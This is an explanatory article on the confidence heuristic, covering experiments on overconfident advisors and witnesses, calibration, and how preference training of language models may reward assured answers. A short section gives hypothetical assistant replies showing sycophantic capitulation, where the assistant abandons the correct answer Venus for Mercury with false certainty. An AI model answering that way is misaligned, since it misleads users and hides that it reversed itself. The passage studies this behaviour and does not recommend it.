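# The Confidence Heuristic and the Social Rewards for Overconfident Advisors

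## Confidence, accuracy and disagreement: the ideas needed

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker is more knowledgeable or more often right. Psychologists mostly study it in situations where an advisor gives a judgement and a listener decides how much to rely on it. The advisor may be a stockbroker, a doctor or a language model, which is a program that produces text in reply to text. The heuristic gives advisors a reason to sound surer than their record warrants. It is also relevant to how language models behave, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better.

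Suppose two financial advisors each judge whether 24 stocks will rise, and each gets 17 right, or roughly 70%. One says he is 70% sure of every call, while the other says he is certain every time. Which one will a client hire?

The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone asked college students to choose between two fictional financial advisors who had made predictions about 24 fictional stocks. Both advisors were right about the same number of stocks, but one was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The published paper, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), reports three experiments, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in each.

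Those students may not have made a mistake. If a client only wants to know which way each stock will go, the two advisors are equally useful. But she can be harmed if she also acts on an advisor's confidence, say by putting all her savings into one "certain" stock, because 7 of the 24 certain calls turn out wrong.

### Stated confidence, accuracy and calibration

Stated confidence is how sure an advisor sounds or claims to be, in numbers or words. Accuracy is how often the advisor is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. When a calibrated advisor makes claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of those claims are true. Here are four imaginary advisors who each make 100 claims.

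| Advisor | Stated confidence in every claim | Claims that are right | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 70 | 0 (calibrated) |
| B | 100% | 70 | +30 points (overconfident) |
| C | 90% | 90 | 0 (calibrated) |
| D | 70% | 90 | −20 points (underconfident) |

A listener who knows only how these advisors sound will rank B first and won't be able to tell A from D. In accuracy, C and D tie for first, and A and B tie for last.

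Calibration is measured over many claims, so a listener can rarely judge it from one. A single error by A is not evidence of poor calibration, because an advisor who is 70% confident should be wrong three times in ten. B is an exception because B claimed to be certain, and one error shows that this was too strong.

An advisor's average confidence can also match their average accuracy when the advisor is poorly calibrated. Suppose an advisor makes 50 claims with 90% confidence and 50 with 50% confidence, and gets 35 right in each batch. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, yet neither batch is calibrated. Even A, whose calibration is perfect, doesn't help the listener guess which 30 claims will be wrong. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, treat the ability to distinguish right claims from wrong ones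 as a separate skill, which they call metacognitive sensitivity. It is the correlation, from one judgement to the next, between an advisor's confidence and whether the advisor is right.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers at least three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them with examples from a quiz:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes she answered five of ten questions correctly and in fact answered three.
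- Overplacement is thinking you rank higher than you do. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers typically ask for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the person is 90% sure contains it. In the earlier studies that Moore and Healy cite, those ranges contained the true value less than half the time.

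Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by an average of 0.79 points but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to another quiz-taker. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48.

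Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they fill the gaps with their prior expectations. Someone who expected a score of 5 and got 1 will guess a bit above 1 for herself and higher still for a stranger. She overestimates her score and also underplaces herself, and vanity isn't needed to explain either error. Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty, with ranges that carried 90.5% confidence containing the true score 73.1% of the time. Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain why.

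Many experiments measure confidence one question at a time, with prompts such as "how likely is it that your answer to this question is right?" When there are two possible answers, people who are too sure of one overestimate their performance on that question and also overstate the precision of their knowledge, so the method can't separate the two errors. The advisors who say "70%" and "certain" are expressing this kind of confidence. In studies of such advisors, "overconfident" usually refers to a mixture of the two errors and gives no information about rank.

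An audience hears an advisor's claims but never sees the private beliefs behind them. The form of overconfidence it meets most often is excess certainty about particular claims, because advisors show it whenever they say "definitely" or give too narrow a range, and a listener who later learns the outcomes can check it. Overestimation becomes visible only if the advisor announces a total ("I get nine in ten right") and someone keeps score. To detect overplacement ("I'm the best in the firm"), the listener also needs the other advisors' results, which clients seldom have. In each case the listener hears the confidence immediately and learns only later, if at all, that it was excessive.

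### Measuring how far advice moves a listener

Hiring is one way to measure trust. The more common one is an experiment that psychologists call the judge–advisor system, where the "judge" is the listener. It runs in three steps. The listener makes a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the listener an advisor's estimate, and the listener gives a final answer. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard measure:

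weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the listener first says 300 km, the advisor says 400 km and the listener settles on 330 km, the weight is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the listener ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A mean of 0.3 is ambiguous because it could come from everyone moving three tenths of the way towards the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it fully while the other seven ignored it.

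When listener and advisor are equally good and judge independently, it makes sense for the listener to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it less. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found weights of 0.32 for advisors whose description suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for descriptions that suggested high quality. Listeners lean towards their own first guess even when they have reason to think the advisor is an expert. The advisor's description was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

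The same design lets experimenters vary confidence while holding accuracy fixed. Zonca and colleagues had participants judge the direction of moving dots, see an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and then revise their own judgement. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 percentage points more confident on average. Across all seven advisers in the first experiment, participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.36, although the advisers were about as accurate as the participants and 0.5 would have been right. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, but they still gave more weight to advisers with higher average confidence, whatever their accuracy. In the regression, the coefficient for a difference in average confidence (0.28) was almost the same as that for a difference in accuracy (0.29).

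A listener can therefore underuse advice in general and still be too impressed by confidence. The weight of advice measures the overall reluctance to use advice, and comparing advisors who differ only in how sure they sound isolates the effect of confidence.

### How developers build an assistant

When the advisor is a language model, its manner comes out of training, which has several stages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train a neural network on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since both patterns occur in documents. Developers can divide this stage further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, splits it into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to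 longer texts.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but it now trains on pairs of prompts and good responses so that it learns to answer. It can learn the tone of those responses along with their content.

Preference training comes next, and it pushes the model towards responses that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the fine-tuning stage and then ranked the model's own outputs from best to worst. The researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and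 reward, to adjust the assistant until its responses scored highly with the reward model. That last step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model had replaced the contractors' judgment, so any preference they had for a certain manner of answering could affect responses that none of them read.

Developers can also train an assistant without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises it, trains the assistant directly on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a fixed rule to check the response, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known solution, so an assured tone doesn't increase the reward.

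Language models' training stages have no single standard order. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces the open model OLMo 2 through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Claims about what "training" does to a model's confidence are therefore risky unless they name the stage.

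Human approval influences training at several of these points. Its influence is most direct when people compare responses. It is weaker when people write the example answers, though they still write what they think a good answer looks like. Users also supply approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "do users like them" among the questions behind the company's reward signals, alongside whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and describes an update that added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Approval can also have an indirect influence. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 set a stronger model's response against a weaker model's, or use another model as the judge. No person chooses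 between those responses, but human preferences may already have shaped the models that produced or judged them.

A contractor comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the students choosing between two financial advisors. If she can't check the facts, she has to judge by something else, and she can easily see how confident each answer sounds.

### Sounding sure and standing firm

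In the standard advice experiment, the advisor speaks once and the listener makes the final decision. In a conversation, the listener can object and the advisor has to respond. How an advisor responds to an objection is separate from how sure the advisor sounded at first. A cautious advisor might say "probably, about 80%", hear an objection that contains no argument, and say "still about 80%". Another might declare an answer beyond doubt and drop it as soon as the listener objects.

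Suppose a user asks an assistant which planet has the hottest surface, and the assistant correctly answers Venus. The user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," an objection used in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026).

*Steadfastness* is keeping an answer after someone disagrees with it. For example, when a user disputes its answer, an assistant might reply, "Yes, it's Venus. Its thick atmosphere traps heat, so it's hotter than Mercury even though Mercury is closer to the Sun."

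*Capitulation* is dropping an answer because someone objects, without new evidence that warrants the change. The assistant capitulates if it replies to the same objection with "I may have got that wrong. Perhaps it's Mercury, but I'm not sure."

*Confident capitulation* is capitulation in which the advisor asserts the new answer with as little doubt as the old one. The assistant replies, "You're right, it's Mercury. It's the closest planet to the Sun, so it's the hottest." Someone who read only this reply would see no sign that the assistant had said the opposite one message earlier.

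The clause about new evidence excludes ordinary corrections, such as an assistant switching from Mercury to Venus after the user quotes measured temperatures for both planets. An assistant that begins with Mercury and keeps that answer through every objection is steadfast but wrong. Capitulation overlaps with sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user when the facts call for correction, qualification or resistance, but sycophancy also includes agreeing with the user from the start.

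Disagreement is hardest to handle when the objection is itself weak evidence. Most people who say "I don't think that's right" have some reason for it, and the advice experiments suggest that people usually give others' opinions too little weight. Yao and colleagues offer a reasonable standard. A model should keep an answer it is confident in when the user gives neither a reason nor an alternative, give a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when it was less confident to begin with. They also test a bare objection separately from one that names another answer ("I think the answer is B"), because naming an alternative gives the model a specific answer to switch to.

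The measurements of bare objections count how often a model abandons a correct answer. This detects capitulation, but distinguishing plain capitulation from confident capitulation also requires measuring how sure the model sounds in its second answer.

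## Why listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in *The confidence heuristic* (1995), a theoretical paper based on game theory, the study of situations where each person's result depends on what the others choose. Their main result is that two people who want the same thing but can't show each other their evidence will reach the best joint choice if the less confident one gives way to the more confident one. This holds only if speakers have no reason to exaggerate, and many advisors have one.

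### Two people who want the same thing

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains the model with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and thought Thai Break was much better than Pasta Milestone. Ben knows nothing useful about either. Both friends would be happiest at Thai Break, less happy at Pasta Milestone, and unhappiest if they failed to agree and missed the meal. Game theorists call this a common-interest game with asymmetric information, because the friends rank the outcomes in the same order but one of them knows more. Ava will probably sound more confident than Ben, and he does well to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister.

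The model assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to how certain they are, and that their certainty depends on how strong their information is. It also assumes that listeners find a claim more persuasive when the speaker makes it more confidently. Thomas and McFadyen regarded the speakers' behaviour as a social norm, though Pulford and colleagues think it could equally be automatic or even instinctive. Wesson (2005), in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, adds that the model is meant for cases where people can't pass on the information itself, so the way they argue has to signal how good it is.

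A small example shows why the pair chooses the right restaurant. In this version of the story, Ben has some evidence too. Each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one at the outset. What Ava has heard makes her 90% sure of Thai Break, and what Ben has separately heard makes him 60% sure of Pasta Milestone. Someone with both pieces of evidence would combine the odds. Ava's evidence favours Thai Break by 9 to 1, and Ben's favours Pasta Milestone by 3 to 2. Together they favour Thai Break by 18 to 3, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

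More generally, if Ava is sure of her option with probability p and Ben is sure of the other with probability q, the combined odds in favour of Ava's option are

p(1 − q) : q(1 − p)

and these favour Ava whenever p is greater than q. The friends can therefore skip both the evidence and the arithmetic. They only have to work out which of them is surer.

For confidence to signal knowledge, people must express it on a shared scale, though it need not be strictly proportional to what they know. If Ben says "definitely" when he is 60% sure and Ava says "probably" when she is 90% sure, Ben wins the argument even though Ava is more sure and neither is lying. People may correct for some of this mismatch. Pulford and colleagues cite an experiment by Bang and colleagues (2017) in which group members intuitively adjusted their statements of confidence to a common scale.

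In Pulford and colleagues' first two experiments, each person earned 40p if both chose the right option, 20p if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. If Ava and Ben played for those amounts, each would earn about 37p on average by following Ava, about 23p by following Ben, and nothing if they stuck to their own opinions. Ben could get his way by claiming to be certain, but he would lose 14p on average. When two people share an interest, an exaggeration that changes the decision moves them both to the option that is less likely to be right, and the one who exaggerated loses as much as the other.

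Now suppose that Pasta Milestone secretly pays Ben 30p for bringing Ava in. Going there is then worth about 53p to him, so he gains by claiming to be certain. Ava behaves exactly as before, but her expected reward falls from 37p to 23p. The assumption about speakers fails because Ben's stated confidence no longer depends on what he knows.

Pulford and colleagues accept this limit. For example, they expect a customer to be unmoved when a used-car dealer says confidently that a car is good for at least five more years, because the two obviously want different things. That may be too optimistic, since people often can't tell how far a financial advisor's or doctor's interests match their own. Wesson asks whether the model still describes people who take advice when the advisor's interests may differ from theirs.

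### Faces, shapes and instant messages

Thomas and McFadyen did not test their model on people, but Pulford and colleagues did in three experiments, each with pairs of students who earned money by agreeing on the right answer. On the key trials, one student had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and neither could see the other's evidence. These roles switched from trial to trial. After talking, each student privately wrote down a choice and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

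In the first experiment, each pair of students looked at nine photographs of suspects. Each member also had an E-FIT, a composite likeness made with software that British police forces use. One member's E-FIT closely resembled one of the suspects, and the other's resembled nobody in particular. The pair sat face to face with a low partition between them and had two minutes to talk. Pulford and colleagues chose faces because it is hard to explain why a resemblance seems strong. The students still tried, comparing ears, hair and a possible earring, and many pairs ran out of time.

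The second experiment used simple geometric shapes. Each person had to say which of two test shapes was closer in size to a target. One member of each pair saw a target close in size to one of the test shapes, while the other saw a target midway between the two. The third experiment used the same shapes, but the researchers randomly assigned pairs either to talk face to face or to sit in separate rooms and type to each other on Slack, a messaging program.

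| Experiment | Task | Channel | Participants | Mean confidence with strong evidence | Mean confidence with weak evidence | Trials won by strong evidence | Trials won by weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Match a likeness to one of nine faces | Face to face | 56 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 60.9% | 31.9% |
| 2 | Choose the closer of two shapes in size | Face to face | 82 | 83.9 | 67.7 | 85.8% | 7.9% |
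| 3 | Same shapes | Face to face or Slack | 78 | 81.9 | 70.7 | 84.8% | 9.6% |

A trial counts as "won by strong evidence" if both people chose the answer that the strong evidence supported, and as "won by weak evidence" if they agreed on any other answer. Some pairs would agree by luck, especially with only two shapes to choose from, and pilot studies with people working alone give a rough idea of how often. With the faces, people in the pilot chose the target on 73% of trials when they had strong evidence and on 7% when they had weak evidence, so two people choosing separately would both pick it about 5% of the time. For the shapes, the figure is about 48%. In both tasks, pairs who talked agreed on the right answer far more often than these estimates.

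The 31.9% in the face experiment probably overstates how persuasive weak evidence was. People with strong evidence (good likenesses) picked the wrong face on 27% of trials in the pilot, when they worked alone. If such a person made the same mistake in the experiment and convinced their partner, Pulford and colleagues credited the partner with weak evidence. Still, partners with weak evidence did mislead some people. Those with strong evidence chose the target on 66% of trials after a conversation, compared with 73% in the pilot.

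The pilot for the shapes also shows that the heuristic can work among people who are too sure of themselves. With weak evidence, people chose the target 53% of the time, close to guessing, yet their average confidence was above 70 on the 100-point scale. With strong evidence, they were right on 90.5% of trials, and their confidence on those trials was about 88. The scale ran from "not at all sure" to "completely sure", so 70 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance, but it is a high rating for a guess. A partner who took that rating at face value would be misled, but one who only compared which of the two was surer would usually follow the right person.

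Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to do better face to face than over Slack, which removes the tone of voice, gestures and facial expressions that can signal confidence. They found no significant difference between the channels in either confidence or persuasion. Pairs evidently managed well with text alone, but with only 39 pairs and a sample size chosen to detect large effects, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

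Much of the information seems to have come from who suggested an answer first. In the third experiment, students did so on 73% of the trials where they had strong evidence and 27% of those where they had weak evidence. Those who more often answered first also persuaded their partners more often, with a correlation of about 0.4 whether their evidence was strong or weak. Merely speaking first made no significant difference, and often showed a lack of confidence, as in "So which one do you think?" A partner may take a quick answer as a sign that the speaker finds the question easy. A quick answer also gives an undecided partner something to agree with, which would help even a speaker who knew nothing. In the same experiment, students with dominant personalities were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak, but not when it was strong.

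These experiments are good evidence that knowledge raises confidence and that the better-informed person then prevails. They are weaker evidence that confidence itself persuades people, because Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence and let confidence follow. Someone with a good likeness could win by pointing out that the eyebrows matched. This is less of a problem with the shapes, which had so little to describe that one pair's entire discussion of a shape was "A?", "A" and "Yeah". But to isolate confidence, an experimenter has to change how sure the speaker sounds without changing what the speaker knows.

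Wesson ran nine linked experiments in which speakers expressed confidence in everyday phrases instead of numbers. Listeners took a speaker's verbal confidence as a sign of accuracy, knowledge and competence, and they relied on it more when they were less confident themselves. That fits the model, since people with little information of their own have the most to gain from following someone else. Listeners who depend most on an advisor's manner are therefore often the least able to check the advice.

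### When a partner can gain by misleading

Pulford, Colman and a colleague later tested what happens when the two people's interests conflict. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 110 students sat face to face in pairs and judged the same kind of shapes, but could now profit from a partner's mistake. If both were right, they earned £30 each, and if both were wrong, they earned £20 each. If only one was right, that student earned £60 and the partner earned £10 or nothing. A lottery decided which two students would receive real money. All the students knew these rules and knew that their partner might have better or worse information.

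The well-informed students were usually honest from the start. In 1,296 trials, the student with strong evidence opened with the right answer 63% of the time, let the partner suggest an answer first 31% of the time, and opened with a wrong answer 6% of the time.

When students opened with the right answer and stuck to it, their partners also chose it on 80% of trials, and when they opened with a lie and stuck to it, their partners chose the wrong answer on 81%. The second figure is uncertain because there were only about 50 such lies, but it suggests that listeners followed persistent liars about as readily as honest partners. The persistent liars averaged £54 a trial and the honest students £36. Listeners were somewhat suspicious, and this often hurt them. On a fifth of the honest trials, they rejected a correct answer and usually earned the lowest payoff.

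These listeners had been told in advance that a partner could gain by misleading them, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were right. Most were persuaded anyway, so knowing about a conflict of interest doesn't stop people from relying on the heuristic. The listeners were in the same position as the customer in the used-car example, though a real customer might be warier of a salesman than these students were of another student.

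The researchers emphasize the students who held back. They interpret this as a way of seeming less sure than one is, so that a poorly informed partner will rely on a bad guess. The results give that tactic only modest support. Students who held back and then gave the right answer earned £36.70 on average, hardly more than those who were honest throughout, and their partners reached the right answer almost as often (78% of the time). Students who held back and then lied earned £52 on average, but this happened on only 42 trials.

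### Two advisors who are right equally often

Price and Stone ran experiments with fictional financial advisors, keeping accuracy fixed and changing only confidence. They were testing a suggestion by Yates and colleagues (1996) that people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgements. The students preferred the more extreme, overconfident advisor to one who was reasonably well calibrated. This preference could have had several causes, such as liking his manner or wanting someone who would make the decision feel easier.

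According to *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, part of the reason was a mistaken belief about the advisors' records. In the second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought they were. In the third, it also affected how many "categorically correct" judgements, meaning those on the right side of 50%, students thought each advisor had made. If a stock rises, an advisor who gave it a 60% chance and one who gave it a 95% chance are both categorically correct. The two advisors made the same number of categorically correct judgements, but students tended to credit the extreme one with more. Students who thought an advisor more knowledgeable or more often right were also more likely to prefer that advisor.

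Price and Stone then built a quantitative model of the choice, which reproduced the basic pattern of their results. One of its assumptions is that people use an advisor's confidence to infer both how much the advisor knows and how many calls the advisor got right. A student who wrongly believed that the extreme advisor got 19 stocks right and the moderate advisor 17 would have a sensible reason to hire the extreme advisor.

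The overconfident advisor's probabilities were worse by the Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Of the two imaginary advisors who each called 17 of 24 stocks correctly, the one who was always 70% sure scores 0.21 and the one who was always certain scores 0.29. Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would score 0.25, better than the certain advisor.

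Pulford and colleagues point out that such research has typically used imaginary scenarios with no money at stake. But participants in Zonca and colleagues' experiment similarly favoured confident advisers, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to hypothetical hiring decisions.

### A confident advisor and certain advice

Whether people dislike uncertain advice seems to depend on how the advisor expresses the uncertainty. In eleven studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons gave participants advice about an uncertain event. Participants made their own forecast, then either rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another.

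An advisor can be confident in his advice even when the advice is that an outcome is uncertain. For example, someone giving advice about a football match might be sure that one team has a 70% chance of winning.

| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident advisor | "The home side will win. I'm confident of that." | "I'm confident that the home side has a 65% chance." |
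| Unconfident advisor | "I'm not sure, but I'd say the home side will win." | "I'm not sure. Perhaps the home side has a 65% chance?" |

A listener can reasonably take "I'm not sure" as a sign that an advisor knows little, because it describes the advisor rather than the match. An estimate such as "a 65% chance" may be the best answer anyone could give, just as even an expert can say only that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An advisor who states such an estimate plainly can seem well informed while admitting that he may be wrong.

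Price and Stone's results conflict with this less than they first appear to, because both of their advisors gave probabilities. Students who preferred the advisor with the more extreme numbers may not have objected to probabilities themselves. A client may be content with "70%" until she meets someone who says "95%" and concludes that he knows more.

Gaertig and Simmons found that participants more often chose an advisor who gave uncertain advice over one who gave certain advice, but Price and Stone's students more often chose the advisor who gave more extreme probabilities. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results conflict. Listeners may discount a flat prediction about an uncertain event because it sounds implausible, but still hear a high probability as a careful estimate. If so, an overconfident advisor would do best to claim a very high probability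 but not certainty.

If listeners punished every sign of uncertainty, a calibrated advisor would have to choose between telling the truth and keeping clients. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that the advisor can often do both by including the uncertainty in the forecast and stating the forecast without apology. Sounding too sure may also put listeners off. In Wesson's experiments, listeners rated speakers as more competent the more confident they sounded, but liked them less when they sounded too confident.

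### Listeners who look for moderate or varying confidence

Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappears when the situation is highly certain.

This exception suggests that reflective listeners compare an advisor's confidence with how predictable the event is. Nobody can be 95% sure which way a share price will move next week, so an advisor who claims to be shows that he doesn't understand the market. But an advisor can reasonably be 95% sure that July will be warmer than January in Madrid, and would seem ignorant if he were only 70% sure. On this view, reflective listeners still treat confidence as evidence of knowledge, but they have some idea of how confident a knowledgeable person would be.

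Palmeira and Heath also found that listeners can treat variation in confidence as a sign of expertise. An advisor who is 95% sure of some forecasts and 60% sure of others seems to be telling easy cases from hard ones, while one who is 85% sure of every forecast does not. Zonca and colleagues call this skill metacognitive sensitivity. An advisor who has it is more useful, because his client can stake more money on the forecasts he is sure of and less on the rest. But an advisor who assigned high and low numbers at random would vary just as much, so the listener can't tell whether he has the skill without knowing how the forecasts turned out.

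The evidence is mixed on whether thoughtful people rely on the confidence heuristic any differently from others. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a higher need for cognition, meaning that they engage in and enjoy thinking more, tended to prefer the overconfident advisor more strongly, as did those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism. Pulford and colleagues measured need for cognition in their first two experiments and found that it made no significant difference to confidence or persuasion. Part of the discrepancy may arise because people who enjoy thinking don't always stop to question a first impression. The pairs in Pulford and colleagues' experiments also had shared interests and usually included a well-informed partner, so reflective students had little reason to resist a confident partner.

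### When following confidence makes sense

The heuristic is most useful when the listener has little other evidence. When people can give reasons that others can check, as with a logic puzzle, a person with the right answer can sometimes win the argument without sounding confident. Pulford and colleagues therefore expect confidence to matter most in judgements that are hard to put into words, and their results fit this. The better-informed student prevailed more often with the shapes, which gave the pair little to discuss, than with the faces, although the shape task was also easier.

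Even overconfident speakers can be worth following. Wesson cites Paese and Kinnaly's (1993) argument that relying on a speaker's confidence is a reasonable strategy because extremely confident people are right more often than less confident ones. Speakers can overstate their certainty and the more confident ones can still tend to be more accurate. A listener goes wrong by also adopting the speaker's level of certainty. In the research Wesson reviews, people's confidence in their decisions generally rises more after advice than their accuracy does, and accuracy sometimes doesn't rise at all.

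How well a confident manner indicates expertise depends on how often non-experts adopt it too. Suppose that half of all advisors are experts, and that 80% of the experts but only 20% of the others speak with great confidence. A client who hears a very confident advisor can infer that there is an 80% chance he is an expert. If a single non-expert learns to talk like an expert, clients will make the same inference about him, and the odds for other advisors will barely change. But if all the non-experts learn to speak confidently as often as the experts do, the chance falls to 50%, and the client can no longer use confidence to tell them apart. Until she notices the change, she will go on trusting confident advisors as much as before.

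Thomas and McFadyen saw that a speaker could exploit the norm by arguing confidently from poor information. He may seem more knowledgeable than he is and, in the short run, get what he wants. They thought he would eventually lose his reputation, once others realised how often he overstated his confidence. That safeguard depends on listeners finding out when he was wrong and remembering how sure he sounded. Until they do, many will presume that his confidence matches his accuracy.

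## What listeners do when an advisor's errors come to light

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed the *presumption of calibration* in a 2008 paper, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, as a rival to the simple confidence heuristic. They argue that listeners trust a confident stranger because they assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and that they stop assuming this once they have evidence about that particular person.

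Both accounts predict that people will favour the more confident of two strangers, but they differ about what happens after a mistake. If listeners equate confidence with knowledge, an advisor who was certain and wrong should still seem better than one who was hesitant and wrong. If they presume that advisors' confidence is calibrated to their accuracy, the advisor who was certain should lose more trust, because the mistake shows that his confidence was a poor guide to his accuracy.

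### Confident witnesses who made a mistake

Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues first tested this with a mock trial, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). They gave 48 students one of four versions of a transcript about a campus break-in. The key witness either said he was certain of his testimony or admitted that he wasn't. In half the versions he also made an error, claiming that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible when he made no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when he did. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, adds that students were as likely to return a guilty verdict when the witness was uncertain and made an error as when he was certain and made none. But only about 12 students read each version,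 so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in verdicts.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses. One witness was sure of everything, while the other was unsure only about what they had been doing earlier that day. Participants then learned that both witnesses were right about the weather but wrong about their earlier activities. They had found the confident witness more credible before learning this, but not afterwards. Jarrett reports that the less confident witness ended up more credible, while Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, describes the two as about equally credible.

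A slip about someone's morning can reasonably affect what people believe about a car crash, because an error can reveal a lot about a person who claims to be certain. Suppose a juror thinks a witness who sounds certain is equally likely to be careful and right 99% of the time, or a bluffer who is right 60% of the time. The bluffer is 40 times as likely to make any given error, so after one error the odds are 40 to 1 that the witness is a bluffer. The juror's confidence in the witness's next claim should fall from about 80% to 61%. A witness who says "I'm about 60% sure" and turns out to be wrong gives the juror much less reason to lose confidence.

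Listeners might also like people who admit some doubt. MacCoun and colleagues tested this in 2008 by adding a witness who was unsure of a detail that proved correct and sure of one that proved wrong. They concluded that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence matched the facts, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom participants found credible.

### Confidence as a guarantee

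Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), give a different reason for punishing confident errors. Speakers can lie or exaggerate, so listeners need some reason to believe them. Speakers can provide one by committing to a message, which means accepting a direct penalty or a loss of reputation if it proves unreliable. Confidence then works like a shop's money-back guarantee, which customers can take as a sign of quality because the shop would lose money by offering it on bad goods.

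*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) reports that Vullioud and colleagues found that listeners were more likely to believe confident speakers but also penalised them more for being wrong. Listeners also penalised them more than speakers they had trusted for some other reason, such as a good record. Both kinds of speaker had given false information, but only the confident ones had guaranteed that it was true.

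If confidence is a guarantee, a speaker with strong evidence can give one in good faith and still be wrong. MacCoun and colleagues tested how people judge such a speaker in their second 2008 experiment. Two witnesses misidentified a passenger in a car, one of them confidently. After participants learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was friends with the driver, the confident witness's credibility returned to its earlier level.

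Pozzi and Mazzarella repeated the experiment online with 108 people. They also ran a second version with 109 people, in which both witnesses identified the right passenger but security footage showed that neither could have seen his face. At each stage, participants chose which witness to believe. These are the percentages who chose the confident one:

| What the footage or later evidence showed | Before any feedback | After learning whether the witnesses were right | After learning what evidence they had |
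| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| Both right, but neither could see the passenger's face | 65% | 74% | 49% |

On a six-point scale, the confident witness's credibility fell from 4.38 to 2.67, then recovered to 4.07 after listeners learned about the twin, slightly but significantly below where it began. The lucky witness ended lower, at 3.43, although he had told the truth.

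These participants were judging whether the witness had good reason to be confident, and they treated the outcome as one piece of evidence. This is sensible, but it can also help an overconfident advisor escape blame. The experimenters presented the twin as a fact, whereas a stockbroker whose "certain" pick collapses supplies his own explanation, perhaps an unforeseeable change in interest rates. A client who can't judge stocks may be unable to tell whether that explanation is a good one.

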